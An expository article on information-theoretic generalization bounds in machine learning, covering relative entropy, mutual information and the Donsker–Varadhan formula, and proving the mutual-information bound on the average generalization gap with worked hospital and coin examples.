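# Relative entropy and mutual information in bounds on learning algorithms

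## The learning setting and its notation

Generalization bounds are mathematical guarantees about how well the output of a learning algorithm will do on new data. Information-theoretic bounds place an upper limit on the difference between performance on the training data and performance on new data. The limit is based on how strongly the output depends on the training data, as measured by relative entropy (how far one probability distribution lies from another) or mutual information (how far two random quantities are from being independent). The reasoning, which is close to Occam's razor, is that an algorithm whose output depends little on its training data cannot have adapted much to chance features of that data.

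Two lines of research arrived at such bounds. The PAC-Bayes line began in the late 1990s, and the line built on mutual information took its present form in 2016 and 2017. According to Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023) in *Generalization Bounds*, the two ran almost in parallel until recently, and researchers discovered many results more than once. Both lines start from the same model of learning.

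### A classification task

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) introduces the model with a medical example. A hospital has patient records, each with two biological markers and a label for whether the patient has a certain disease. It wants a rule that predicts the disease from the markers. One record is an example, Z, and the n records given to the algorithm form the training set, S = (Z_1, ..., Z_n). A hypothesis w is a candidate rule, such as a straight line across the plane of marker values or the parameters of a neural network. The loss ℓ(w, z) scores the rule w on the record z. In this example, it is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

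The theory assumes that the records are independent draws from the same unknown distribution P_Z. This is roughly reasonable for patients from one population, in one hospital, under one protocol. Patients at a second hospital in a high-altitude city have lower blood oxygen, so their records follow a different distribution, and guarantees proved for the first hospital do not carry over to the second.

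Each hypothesis then has two scores. The training loss is its average loss on the records in hand, and the population loss is its expected loss on a new patient:

L_S(w) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(w, Z_i)  and  L(w) = E[ℓ(w, Z)].

The generalization gap is gen(w, S) = L(w) − L_S(w). The hospital cares about L(w) but can compute only L_S(w), so an upper bound on the gap gives it an upper bound on L(w).

A lookup table can have a large gap. It repeats the recorded label for any patient in the training set and predicts "healthy" for everyone else, so its training loss is 0. If 30% of patients have the disease and no new patient exactly matches an old one, its population loss is 0.3, and so is the gap. A good rule needs both a low training loss and a small gap. Predicting "healthy" for everyone gives a small gap, because the error rate is about the same on old and new patients, but it misses every sick patient.

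### The algorithm as a conditional distribution

Most modern training procedures involve randomness. A neural network, for example, starts from random weights and processes its examples in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. The theory therefore represents a learning algorithm as a conditional distribution P_{W|S}, which gives a distribution over possible output hypotheses for each training set S. W denotes the random output, and w denotes a particular hypothesis. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) writes the same object as a function, W = A(S, R), where a separate random variable R contains all of the algorithm's randomness.

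A deterministic algorithm is the special case in which P_{W|S} puts probability 1 on a single hypothesis for each training set. The standard example is empirical risk minimization, which returns a hypothesis with the lowest training loss. W is still random in this case because it depends on the random training set S.

Together, P_Z and P_{W|S} determine the joint distribution P_{W,S} of output and data. Averaging P_{W|S} over all the training sets the hospital might have collected gives the marginal P_W, the distribution of outputs for someone who does not know which patients are in the sample. Information theorists think of P_{W|S} as a noisy channel that takes in the data set and outputs the hypothesis, so it is natural to measure how much information passes through it.

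### Assessing a hypothesis fixed in advance

Suppose a textbook printed a diagnostic rule w years before the hospital collected a single record. Checking it is easy. The losses ℓ(w, Z_1), ..., ℓ(w, Z_n) are independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean L(w), and L_S(w) is their average. Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a reprint of his 1963 paper, bounded the chance that such an average strays from its mean. For losses in [0, 1] and any t > 0, his inequality reads

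P( L(w) − L_S(w) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Doubling the right-hand side covers deviations in both directions, as in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*.

Proofs of information-theoretic bounds mostly use a different form of the result, about an exponential moment. For every real λ,

E_S[ exp( λ(L(w) − L_S(w)) ) ] ≤ exp( λ²/(8n) ).

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the tail bound from this form. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random variable with mean m exceeds a level a with probability at most m/a. Apply it to the exponential above, and for any λ > 0 the gap exceeds t with probability at most exp(λ²/(8n) − λt). The choice λ = 4nt makes this smallest, and the result is exp(−2nt²). Now set that equal to a small number δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

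L(w) ≤ L_S(w) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05 the extra term is about 0.039. If the textbook rule errs on 10% of the records, the hospital can state with 95% confidence that it errs on at most 13.9% of future patients. The extra term does not depend on the rule's complexity, so it would be the same 3.9 percentage points for a neural network with a billion parameters, as long as nobody used these records to build it.

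W can be random, as long as it is independent of S. Xu and Raginsky (2017) use this independent case as their benchmark in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. For losses in [0, 1], ln(2/δ)/(2α²) examples are then enough to keep the gap within α in either direction with probability at least 1 − δ. For α = δ = 0.05, that is 738 patients.

### Choosing the hypothesis with the same data

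When the hospital learns the rule W from the same 1,000 records, W depends on all the records, and every term ℓ(W, Z_i) depends on W. L_S(W) is then no longer an average of independent numbers with mean L(W), so the proof above does not apply.

For empirical risk minimization the direction of the error is clear as well. The average of a minimum is at most the minimum of the averages, so

E[L_S(W)] = E[min_w L_S(w)] ≤ min_w E[L_S(w)] = min_w L(w).

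On average, the training loss of the selected hypothesis is no higher than the population loss of the best available hypothesis, and so no higher than the selected hypothesis's own population loss.

With ten patients and 1,000 rules that predict by independent coin tosses, every rule has a population loss of one half. Any given rule gets all ten patients right with probability 1/1,024, but the probability that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 62%. A hospital that keeps the best scorer will therefore, more often than not, see a perfect record from a rule that is no better than chance. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each rule separately, but it does not cover a rule chosen based on the outcome.

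One solution is to hold out some records as a test set. The chosen rule is independent of those records, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again, but fewer records are left for training. A test score also doesn't show why the algorithm did well or badly, which is a large part of what theorists want to learn from a bound.

The classical repair, for a finite list of M hypotheses written down before the data arrive, is to make the guarantee hold for all of them at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and with Hoeffding's inequality it shows that some hypothesis on the list has a gap above t with probability at most M exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every w on the list simultaneously,

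L(w) ≤ L_S(w) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The statement holds for every w, so it holds for the one the algorithm returns, however the algorithm chose it. Covering every w introduces the term ln M, which Alquier attributes to having to learn which of the M predictors is best. In the coin-toss example (n = 10, M = 1,000, δ = 0.05), the bound adds 0.70 to the training error. A perfect training score therefore guarantees only an error rate below 70%, which is consistent with the true 50%.

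The extra term grows slowly with the number of hypotheses M because it depends on M only through ln M. With 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05, it is 0.070 for a thousand hypotheses and 0.092 for a million. But M can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that d parameters stored at 64 bits allow at most 2^(64d) hypotheses, so ln M can reach 64d ln 2, about 44 per parameter. A straight-line rule on two markers has three parameters, and its extra term is 0.26 for the same 1,000 patients. With a million parameters, the extra term is above 1, and so uninformative about an error rate, until the hospital has some 22 million patients.

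For infinite classes of yes-or-no classifiers, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces ln M. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the class has VC dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in it has a gap of at most a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

The ln M term does not depend on the algorithm. It is the same for a procedure that searches the whole list as for one that ignores its data and always returns the first rule, although Hoeffding's inequality alone would suffice for the latter. Information-theoretic bounds replace ln M with a quantity that depends on how the algorithm uses the data. PAC-Bayes bounds use relative entropy, and bounds on the average gap use mutual information. On a list of M hypotheses, the mutual information between output and data is at most ln M, as Xu and Raginsky note,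 and it is zero for the procedure that ignores its data.

### Three kinds of guarantee

The union bound is an example of a "probably approximately correct", or PAC, guarantee. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, introduced the idea by asking for an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in h and, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, finds a program whose error is at most 1/h. Valiant used h for both the error and the probability of failure, but remarked that two parameters would be more precise. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, used two, an accuracy parameter ε and a confidence parameter δ. "Approximately correct" means that the error is at most ε, and "probably" means that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of examples. Work on generalization bounds has kept both parameters but mostly dropped the limit on running time.

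Bounds from the union bound or VC dimension hold for all hypotheses at once. For a randomized algorithm P_{W|S}, one can require a weaker guarantee, and *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density* (Hellström and Durisi, 2020) distinguishes three kinds.

An average guarantee limits the gap averaged over both data and output:

| E_{W,S}[gen(W, S)] | ≤ ε.

A bound on the average gap describes what would happen over many hospitals, each collecting its own records and running the same algorithm. These bounds are the easiest to prove and the least informative about any one hospital. Positive and negative gaps can cancel. For example, an algorithm with a gap of +0.3 on half of all training sets and −0.3 on the other half has an average gap of zero.

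A PAC-Bayes guarantee is about the training set actually in hand. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S,

E_{W∼P_{W|S}}[gen(W, S)] ≤ ε.

These bounds still average over the output, which suits a system that draws a fresh hypothesis from P_{W|S} each time someone uses it. Many of them also hold for all output distributions simultaneously, so the hospital can choose the distribution after looking at its records.

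Under a single-draw guarantee, which drops the remaining average, gen(W, S) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the joint draw of S and W. This is the relevant guarantee for a hospital that trains one network and uses it for years. *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2022) describes it as the hardest kind to obtain. It also concerns one particular algorithm, so the output distribution cannot be chosen afterwards.

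The strength of both kinds of probabilistic bound depends heavily on how δ enters. Hellström and Durisi reserve the name "high-probability bound" for bounds that depend at most logarithmically on 1/δ. When δ shrinks from 0.05 to 0.001, ln(1/δ) grows from 3.0 to 6.9, while 1/δ grows from 20 to 1,000. A bound that contains 1/δ directly can therefore be nearly useless at the confidence levels a hospital would want.

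### Rival notations

The literature has no common notation, which can cause misreadings. PAC-Bayes bounds involve two distributions over hypotheses, a prior chosen without looking at the training set and a posterior that may depend on it. These names don't imply the use of Bayes' rule. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) writes P for the posterior and Q for the prior. *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* writes Q_{W|S} for the posterior, and P_W is one possible prior.

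| Source | Training set | Hypothesis | Posterior | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Raginsky | S | W | P_{W∣S} | Q |
| Hellström and colleagues | Z | W | P_{W∣Z} | Q_W |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues | S | H | P_H^S | Q |
| Alquier | S | θ | ρ̂ | π |
| *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* | S | W | P | Q |
| *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* | S | W | Q_{W∣S} | π or P_W |
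| From here on | S | W | ρ, or P_{W∣S} for a given algorithm | π |

Hellström and Durisi use Z for the data and S for a random choice of which examples go into training. Xu and Raginsky use "generalization error" for the gap L(W) − L_S(W), while Alquier uses it for the population loss, so the same phrase can refer to 0.04 in one paper and 0.14 in another. From here on, "generalization gap" means the difference and "population loss" means the expected loss on a new example. Losses lie in [0, 1] unless stated otherwise, and ln is the natural logarithm.

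## Definitions of relative entropy and mutual information

Theorists measure how strongly an algorithm depends on its data by comparing the distribution of its outputs with a reference distribution that does not depend on the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that many measures of discrepancy would work, but the traditional choices are relative entropy and mutual information. Mutual information is the relative entropy between two particular distributions.

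### Relative entropy on a finite set

Let P and Q be two distributions on the same finite set. The relative entropy of P with respect to Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ_a P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) ).

The relative entropy of a distribution P with respect to a distribution Q is a sum over outcomes. Each outcome contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under Q, weighted by its probability under P. An outcome that never occurs under P contributes nothing. If an outcome is possible under P but impossible under Q, the relative entropy is infinite. Natural logarithms give a value in nats, and dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the quantity in 1951, which is why many authors call it the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence.

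Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 (P) and that a sceptic believes it is fair (Q). Each head multiplies the odds in favour of P by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each tail multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If P is true, the logarithm of this factor averages

0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368 nats per flip.

Relative entropy is the average evidence per observation for P over Q when P is true. After ten flips, the evidence averages 3.68 nats, or odds of about 40 to 1 for P.

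Swapping P and Q for the same two coins gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats, so D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, use a more extreme pair, a fair coin and a coin that always lands heads. The relative entropy of the fair coin with respect to the always-heads coin is infinite, because a single tail rules out the always-heads coin. The relative entropy of the always-heads coin with respect to the fair coin is only one bit, because a run of heads makes the always-heads coin more likely but never proves it. Relative entropy also violates the triangle inequality, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.

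Learning theory puts the posterior ρ first and the prior π second, and this order matters. The relative entropy D(ρ‖π) is infinite if the posterior gives weight to a hypothesis that the prior excludes, but covering many hypotheses that the posterior never uses adds only a finite amount. For example, if the prior is uniform over M hypotheses and the posterior puts all its weight on one of them, D(ρ‖π) = ln M, the same term that the union bound produced.

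### Density ratios and infinite values

The weights of a neural network vary continuously, and under a continuous distribution every individual weight vector has probability zero. The ratio P(a)/Q(a) is then 0/0, and a ratio of densities has to replace it. The general definition uses a function dP/dQ, the density ratio or Radon–Nikodym derivative, which satisfies

P(E) = ∫_E (dP/dQ) dQ

for every event E. In words, reweighting Q by this function produces P. On a finite set the function is the ratio of probabilities, and for continuous distributions it is the ratio of densities. The relative entropy is then

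D(P‖Q) = E_P[ ln(dP/dQ) ].

The density ratio exists only if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, written P ≪ Q, meaning that every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. Without this condition, reweighting Q cannot produce P, because zero times any weight is still zero. Hellström and colleagues give the example of estimating the average of a function under a Gaussian distribution from samples that are always 0 or 1. However these samples are weighted, they give no information about the function's values at other points.

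If absolute continuity fails, D(P‖Q) is defined to be infinite. This convention is natural because, as Polyanskiy and Wu show, if we divide the space into finitely many cells, the relative entropy between the cell probabilities grows without limit as the cells get finer. D(P‖Q) can also be infinite when P ≪ Q. For example, a Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that its relative entropy with respect to a Gaussian is infinite, although both have positive density everywhere.

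For two Gaussians the value is finite and has a closed form:

D( N(m, s²) ‖ N(0, σ²) ) = m²/(2σ²) + ½( s²/σ² − 1 − ln(s²/σ²) ).

The first term grows as the mean moves away from the reference, and the rest measures the difference between the spreads. With m = 0 and σ = 1, the relative entropy is 1.81 nats for a standard deviation of s = 0.1 and 4.11 nats for s = 0.01. It grows without limit as s shrinks to zero, so it is infinite when a weight is fixed at one exact value.

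### Properties that the proofs use

Relative entropy D(P‖Q) is never negative, and it is zero only if P = Q. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. D(P‖Q) is the average under Q of x ln x, where x = dP/dQ. The function x ln x is convex and x has average 1 under Q, so D(P‖Q) is at least 1 · ln 1 = 0. In learning theory, non-negativity justifies dropping a leftover relative entropy in a proof to get an inequality. Hellström and colleagues prove the Donsker–Varadhan formula this way, and the mutual-information bound depends on that formula.

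**The chain rule.** For a pair (X, Y), the relative entropy splits into a part for X and a part for Y given X:

D(P_{X,Y}‖Q_{X,Y}) = D(P_X‖Q_X) + E_{x∼P_X}[ D(P_{Y|X=x}‖Q_{Y|X=x}) ].

This holds because the joint density ratio is a product of two ratios, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If the components are independent under both distributions, their relative entropies add up, as they did for the ten coin flips. In learning theory, the chain rule relates the information in a whole training set to the information in its individual examples. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) bases its bound on the mutual information between the algorithm's output and a single example.

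**The data-processing inequality.** Take X from either P_X or Q_X and pass it through the same transformation, random or not, to get Y. Then

D(P_Y‖Q_Y) ≤ D(P_X‖Q_X).

If the same transformation produces Y from X under both P and Q, then D(P_Y‖Q_Y) ≤ D(P_X‖Q_X). This is the data processing inequality, and it follows from applying the chain rule to (X, Y) in both orders. With X first, the second term is zero because the transformation is the same under P and Q, so the total is D(P_X‖Q_X). With Y first, the same total equals D(P_Y‖Q_Y) plus a non-negative term. For a learning algorithm, this means that rounding or compressing a trained network cannot make it more dependent on the training data, as long as the procedure does not use the data again. Xu and Raginsky use the inequality to show that the output shares no more information with the list of all hypotheses' training losses than with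 the training set, since the set determines the losses.

A useful special case keeps only whether some event E happened. It gives

kl( P(E) ‖ Q(E) ) ≤ D(P‖Q),

where kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the binary relative entropy, that is, the relative entropy between two coins. Suppose that a gap above five percentage points has probability 0.001 under Q, and that D(P‖Q) is 1 nat. Solving the inequality shows that such a gap has probability at most about 0.22 under P. One nat is thus enough to turn a very rare event into a fairly common one, but not into a near-certainty.

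**Pinsker's inequality.** The total variation TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under P and under Q. Pinsker's inequality is

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( D(P‖Q) / 2 ).

For two coins with heads probabilities q and p, Pinsker's inequality is kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(q − p)². Applying data processing to the event E on which P and Q differ most extends it to all distributions. The average of a loss in [0, 1] differs by at most TV(P, Q) between the two distributions, so the inequality turns a bound on relative entropy, in nats, into a bound on the difference in average loss. PAC-Bayes proofs use the two-coin version to turn a bound on kl between training loss and population loss into a bound on the gap between them.

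For the 0.9 coin and the fair coin, the total variation is 0.4, and Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.429. When the relative entropy exceeds 2 nats, Pinsker's bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Hellström and colleagues also list the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − exp(−D(P‖Q))), whose bound stays below 1 for any finite relative entropy but is weaker than Pinsker's when the relative entropy is small. For these coins it gives 0.555.

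### Mutual information

The mutual information between the output and the training set is

I(W;S) = D( P_{W,S} ‖ P_W P_S ).

The joint distribution P_{W,S} describes the pair the hospital gets when it collects records S and trains a rule W on them. To draw from the product of marginals P_W P_S, the hospital would train a rule in the same way but pair it with the records of n new patients from the same population. The rule and the records would each have the same distribution as before, but they would be independent.

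On the new records, the average loss of the rule equals its population loss on average. The average generalization gap is therefore a difference between two averages of the same function:

E[gen(W, S)] = E_{P_W P_S}[L_S(W)] − E_{P_{W,S}}[L_S(W)].

If the joint distribution is close to the product of the marginals, these two averages must also be close. Mutual information measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is zero exactly when the output W is independent of the data S, and it is symmetric, so W carries as much information about S as S does about W.

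Two product distributions appear in these calculations and are easy to confuse. The product P_S = P_Z × ... × P_Z expresses the assumption that the examples are independent of one another, which holds whatever the algorithm does with them. Under P_W P_S, the output W is also independent of the examples S, which is true of the actual pair (W, S) only if the algorithm ignores its data.

| Distribution of (W, S) | Examples independent of one another? | W independent of the examples? |
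|---|---|---|
| P_{W,S}: a rule with its own training set | Yes | Only if the algorithm ignores its data |
| P_W P_S: a rule with fresh data | Yes | Yes |

The notation is also confusing. Xu and Raginsky write μ for P_Z and use ⊗ in three ways: μ^{⊗n} is the distribution of n independent examples, P_S ⊗ P_W is the distribution of a hypothesis and a training set that are independent of each other, and μ^{⊗n} ⊗ P_{W|S} is the joint distribution, in which W depends on S. Hellström and colleagues use Z for both a single example and the whole training set, distinguished only by bold type.

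### One coin flip as a training set

In a simple example, the training set is one fair coin flip, Z, with values 0 and 1. The algorithm outputs W = Z with probability 0.9 and the opposite value with probability 0.1. W and Z are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every entry of the product distribution is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| W | Z | Joint probability | Product probability | Ratio | ln of the ratio |
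|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.588 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −1.609 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −1.609 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.588 |

Averaging the last column under the joint distribution gives

I(W;Z) = 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats,

or 0.531 bits. The output matches its own training flip 90% of the time, and it matches an unrelated flip 50% of the time.

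The last column is the information density,

ι(w, s) = ln( dP_{W,S} / d(P_W P_S) )(w, s),

whose average under the joint distribution is the mutual information. Research on language processing knows it as pointwise mutual information. Individual values can be negative. Here a mismatch between W and Z is evidence that they came from separate draws. A high density is rare for unrelated pairs, since under P_W P_S the probability that ι exceeds t is at most e^{−t}, as Polyanskiy and Wu show. Single-draw guarantees can use the density because they involve no average.

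### An average over training sets

Mutual information is also an average of relative entropies between distributions over hypotheses. By the definition of conditional probability, the joint probability of w and s is P_S(s) P_{W|S}(w|s). Substituting this into the density ratio cancels P_S:

I(W;S) = E_{W,S}[ ln( P_S(S) P_{W|S}(W|S) / (P_W(W) P_S(S)) ) ]

= E_S[ E_{W∼P_{W|S}}[ ln( P_{W|S}(W|S) / P_W(W) ) ] ]

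= E_S[ D(P_{W|S}‖P_W) ].

For continuous outputs, the same result follows from the chain rule with S first, because D(P_S‖P_S) = 0.

The mutual information I(W;S) is the average over training sets of D(P_{W|S}‖P_W), which compares the output distribution for one training set with the marginal. In the coin example, either value of Z gives a 0.9 coin compared with a fair one, so the relative entropy is 0.368 nats in both cases and on average. Hellström and Durisi report that the quantity for a particular training set is called "disintegrated mutual information". It can vary a great deal from one training set to another, and I(W;S) does not capture that variation.

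The hospital can't compute either quantity exactly, because P_W depends on the unknown distribution of patients. Replacing P_W with a fixed prior π avoids this problem, but makes the average relative entropy at least as large as it is with P_W. Dependence on the patient distribution also has an advantage. Xu and Raginsky argue that mutual information can follow the generalization gap more closely than VC dimension does, because it depends on the data distribution, the list of hypotheses and the algorithm.

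### Entropy formulas and their limits

For outputs from a finite or countable list, mutual information is also a reduction in uncertainty. The entropy of W is

H(W) = Σ_w P_W(w) ln( 1 / P_W(w) ),

and the conditional entropy H(W|S) is the entropy of P_{W|S}, averaged over training sets. If both are finite,

I(W;S) = H(W) − H(W|S).

In the coin example, H(W) = ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The output differs from the coin flip 10% of the time, so H(W|Z) = 0.325 nats. The mutual information is the difference, which is again 0.368 nats. It would rise to 0.693 nats if the algorithm always copied the flip, and fall to zero if the algorithm copied the flip only half of the time.

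Conditional entropy is never negative and H(W) is at most ln M for M hypotheses, so I(W;S) ≤ H(W) ≤ ln M. This proves the limit of ln M from the previous section. For a deterministic algorithm, H(W|S) = 0, so I(W;S) = H(W), which measures how much the output varies between training sets. If such an algorithm chooses among 1,000 rules but picks the same one for 99% of training sets, its mutual information is at most 0.125 nats, compared with the general limit of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats.

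The formula for mutual information as entropy minus conditional entropy can fail even when the output takes only countably many values. If the output ignores the data and has infinite entropy, the mutual information is zero, but the formula gives infinity minus infinity. The definition as a relative entropy avoids this problem.

For continuous outputs with a density p, an integral replaces the sum and gives the differential entropy h(W) = −∫ p(w) ln p(w) dw. The formula I(W;S) = h(W) − h(W|S) still holds when both terms exist and are finite. But h(W) is a poor measure of information by itself, because it can be negative and depends on the units. Multiplying W by a positive constant a adds ln a. If the hospital's rule is a threshold on body weight, changing from kilograms to grams adds 6.9 nats to h(W). It adds the same amount to h(W|S), so the mutual information doesn't change, nor does it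 change under any other one-to-one relabelling of the hypotheses. The bound I(W;S) ≤ H(W) does not hold in general if h(W) replaces H(W).

### Deterministic algorithms with continuous outputs

Suppose that the hospital uses the average of a continuous blood marker as its diagnostic threshold. The output is a deterministic function W = f(S), and no single value of W has positive probability. Consider the event that the output is exactly the one the algorithm would compute from the accompanying data:

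E = { (w, s) : w = f(s) }.

Under the joint distribution, the event E that the threshold equals f(s) has probability 1. Under the product distribution, the threshold and the records come from different groups of patients, so for every s the threshold equals f(s) with probability zero, and E therefore has probability zero. The joint distribution is thus not absolutely continuous with respect to the product, and I(W;S) = ∞.

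A deterministic learning algorithm can have finite mutual information between its data and its output even when the data are continuous. If it returns one of M rules, the mutual information is at most ln M. Hellström and colleagues are therefore too broad when they state at one point that I(X;Y) is infinite whenever X is continuous and Y is a deterministic function of X, though for learning algorithms they require both the data and the output to be continuous. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that I(X;X) is infinite unless X is discrete, which implies that a deterministic algorithm has infinite mutual information whenever its output is not discrete. This holds even if the output is continuous in only 1% of cases and takes one fixed value in the rest.

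Random noise makes the value finite. Let the marker have a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and let the algorithm add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the average of n readings. Polyanskiy and Wu's formula for a Gaussian signal with Gaussian noise then gives

I(W;S) = ½ ln( 1 + 1/(nσ²) ).

For 100 patients, I(W;S) is 0.35 nats at σ = 0.1, 2.31 at σ = 0.01 and 4.61 at σ = 0.001. As σ shrinks, each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3 nats, so I(W;S) grows without limit. Yet the average of 100 readings has a sampling error of 0.1, so noise of 0.01 or 0.001 makes almost no difference to how the threshold performs on new patients. Most of the extra information is in decimal places that hardly affect the loss. An infinite I(W;S) is therefore not evidence of overfitting, though it makes any bound based on I(W;S) vacuous.

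On a real computer, parameters have finite precision, so the mutual information is at most ln M, where M is the number of possible outputs. For a large network, ln M can far exceed the number of examples. Conditional mutual information, a later refinement, stays finite even for exact continuous outputs. Like mutual information, PAC-Bayes bounds can be infinite when the prior is continuous. Training usually ends with one fixed set of weights, and a posterior that puts all its probability on a single point has infinite relative entropy with respect to any continuous prior. Polyanskiy and Wu write that for a while this seemed to be an unavoidable limitation of PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks.

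## Bounding the average generalization gap by mutual information

If losses lie between 0 and 1, the average generalization gap of any learning algorithm satisfies

| E[gen(W, S)] | ≤ √( I(W;S) / (2n) ).

Xu and Raginsky published a general form of this bound in 2017. They built on Russo and Zou's 2016 paper, *Controlling Bias in Adaptive Data Analysis Using Information Theory*, which is about analysts who look at their results before choosing which one to report. The proof has two main steps, which Hellström and colleagues find in most proofs in the field. First, a change of measure replaces the hard-to-analyze joint distribution of output and data with the product of their marginals. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the gap under that product.

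### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

Let P and Q be two distributions, and let f be a function for which E_Q[e^f] is finite. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality is

E_P[f] ≤ D(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^f].

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, E_P[f] ≤ D(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^f], bounds an average under P using an average under Q and the relative entropy between them. With E_Q[f] in place of log E_Q[e^f], the inequality could fail, because P may assign much more probability than Q to outcomes where f is large. The exponential gives those outcomes more weight, and D(P‖Q) limits how much more probable they can be under P.

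For the proof, assume that D(P‖Q) is finite, since otherwise there is nothing to show. Reweight Q by e^f to get a new distribution G:

dG/dQ = e^f / E_Q[e^f].

The logarithm of dP/dG is then ln(dP/dQ) − f + ln E_Q[e^f]. Averaging it under P gives

D(P‖G) = D(P‖Q) − E_P[f] + ln E_Q[e^f].

Relative entropy is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero, which is the inequality.

Equality holds when P = G, that is, when f equals ln(dP/dQ) plus a constant. The best choice of f therefore recovers the relative entropy exactly:

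D(P‖Q) = sup_f { E_P[f] − ln E_Q[e^f] }.

This is the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula. If f is fixed and P varies, the largest value of E_P[f] − D(P‖Q) is ln E_Q[e^f], and G attains it. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) credits this second form to Gibbs in 1902, before Donsker and Varadhan's 1975 paper. PAC-Bayes proofs rely on it because a single exponential average under Q gives a bound that holds for every P at once.

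### Proof of the bound

The first step applies the inequality to the pair (W, S). Take P to be the joint distribution P_{W,S}, Q the product P_W P_S, and f the gap multiplied by a number λ > 0. The relative entropy between these two distributions is the mutual information, so

λ E[gen(W, S)] ≤ I(W;S) + ln E_{P_W P_S}[ exp(λ gen(W, S)) ].

This step costs I(W;S) nats, and it is the only place where the dependence of the output on the data enters.

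Next, fix a hypothesis w. Hoeffding's exponential bound gives

E_S[ exp(λ gen(w, S)) ] ≤ exp( λ²/(8n) ).

The exponential of a sum is a product, and because the examples are independent, the average of this product is the product of n separate averages. Each is at most exp(λ²/(8n²)), so their product is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). If the hospital had instead entered one patient's record n times, the exponent would be λ²/8 and the final bound would not improve with n. Hoeffding's inequality can also make the bound looser than necessary, because it allows for the largest variance that a loss in [0, 1] can have, which is 1/4, while a rule that errs on 1% of patients has a loss variance of about 0.01.

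The third step averages over W. Under the product distribution, W is independent of S, so the training set still consists of independent draws from P_Z once W = w is known. The previous inequality therefore applies to every value of W. Its right-hand side does not depend on w, so averaging costs nothing:

E_{P_W P_S}[ exp(λ gen(W, S)) ] ≤ exp( λ²/(8n) ).

Under the joint distribution this argument would fail, because knowing which rule the algorithm chose changes the distribution of the records.

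Combining the three steps and dividing by λ gives

E[gen(W, S)] ≤ I(W;S)/λ + λ/(8n).

A small λ makes the first term large, and a large λ makes the second term large. The best choice is λ = √(8n I(W;S)), which makes both terms equal to √(I(W;S)/(8n)), so their sum is √(I(W;S)/(2n)). Optimizing λ adds no extra term to the bound, because λ depends only on n and I(W;S), which do not vary with the records the hospital happens to collect. If I(W;S) = 0, letting λ shrink to zero shows that the average gap is at most zero. Repeating the argument with −λ bounds the average gap from below, which justifies the absolute value.

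Pinsker's inequality gives a shorter proof but a much weaker bound. The average gap is the difference between the average training losses under the product and joint distributions, so Pinsker's inequality bounds it by √(I(W;S)/2). Scarlett (2019) points out in his lecture slides *Information-Theoretic Limits for Inference, Learning, and Optimization* that this bound lacks the crucial factor 1/√n. For a mutual information of 2 nats and 1,000 patients, Pinsker's bound is 1, which is useless for an error rate, while the bound above is 0.032. The bound above is smaller because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the training loss being an average of n independent terms.

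In the first step, f should be the generalization gap rather than the training loss L_S(W). Xu and Raginsky use the training loss, arguing that because L_S(w) stays close to its mean for each fixed w, L_S(W) does too when W is independent of S. This is not true in general. Suppose an algorithm ignores its data and outputs either a perfect rule or one that is always wrong, with equal probability. Then L_S(W) is 0 or 1 with equal probability, however large n is. Subtracting the population loss of each w removes this variation. Hellström and colleagues and Scarlett both prove the bound this way, so the theorem is still correct.

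### An exact check on the coin example

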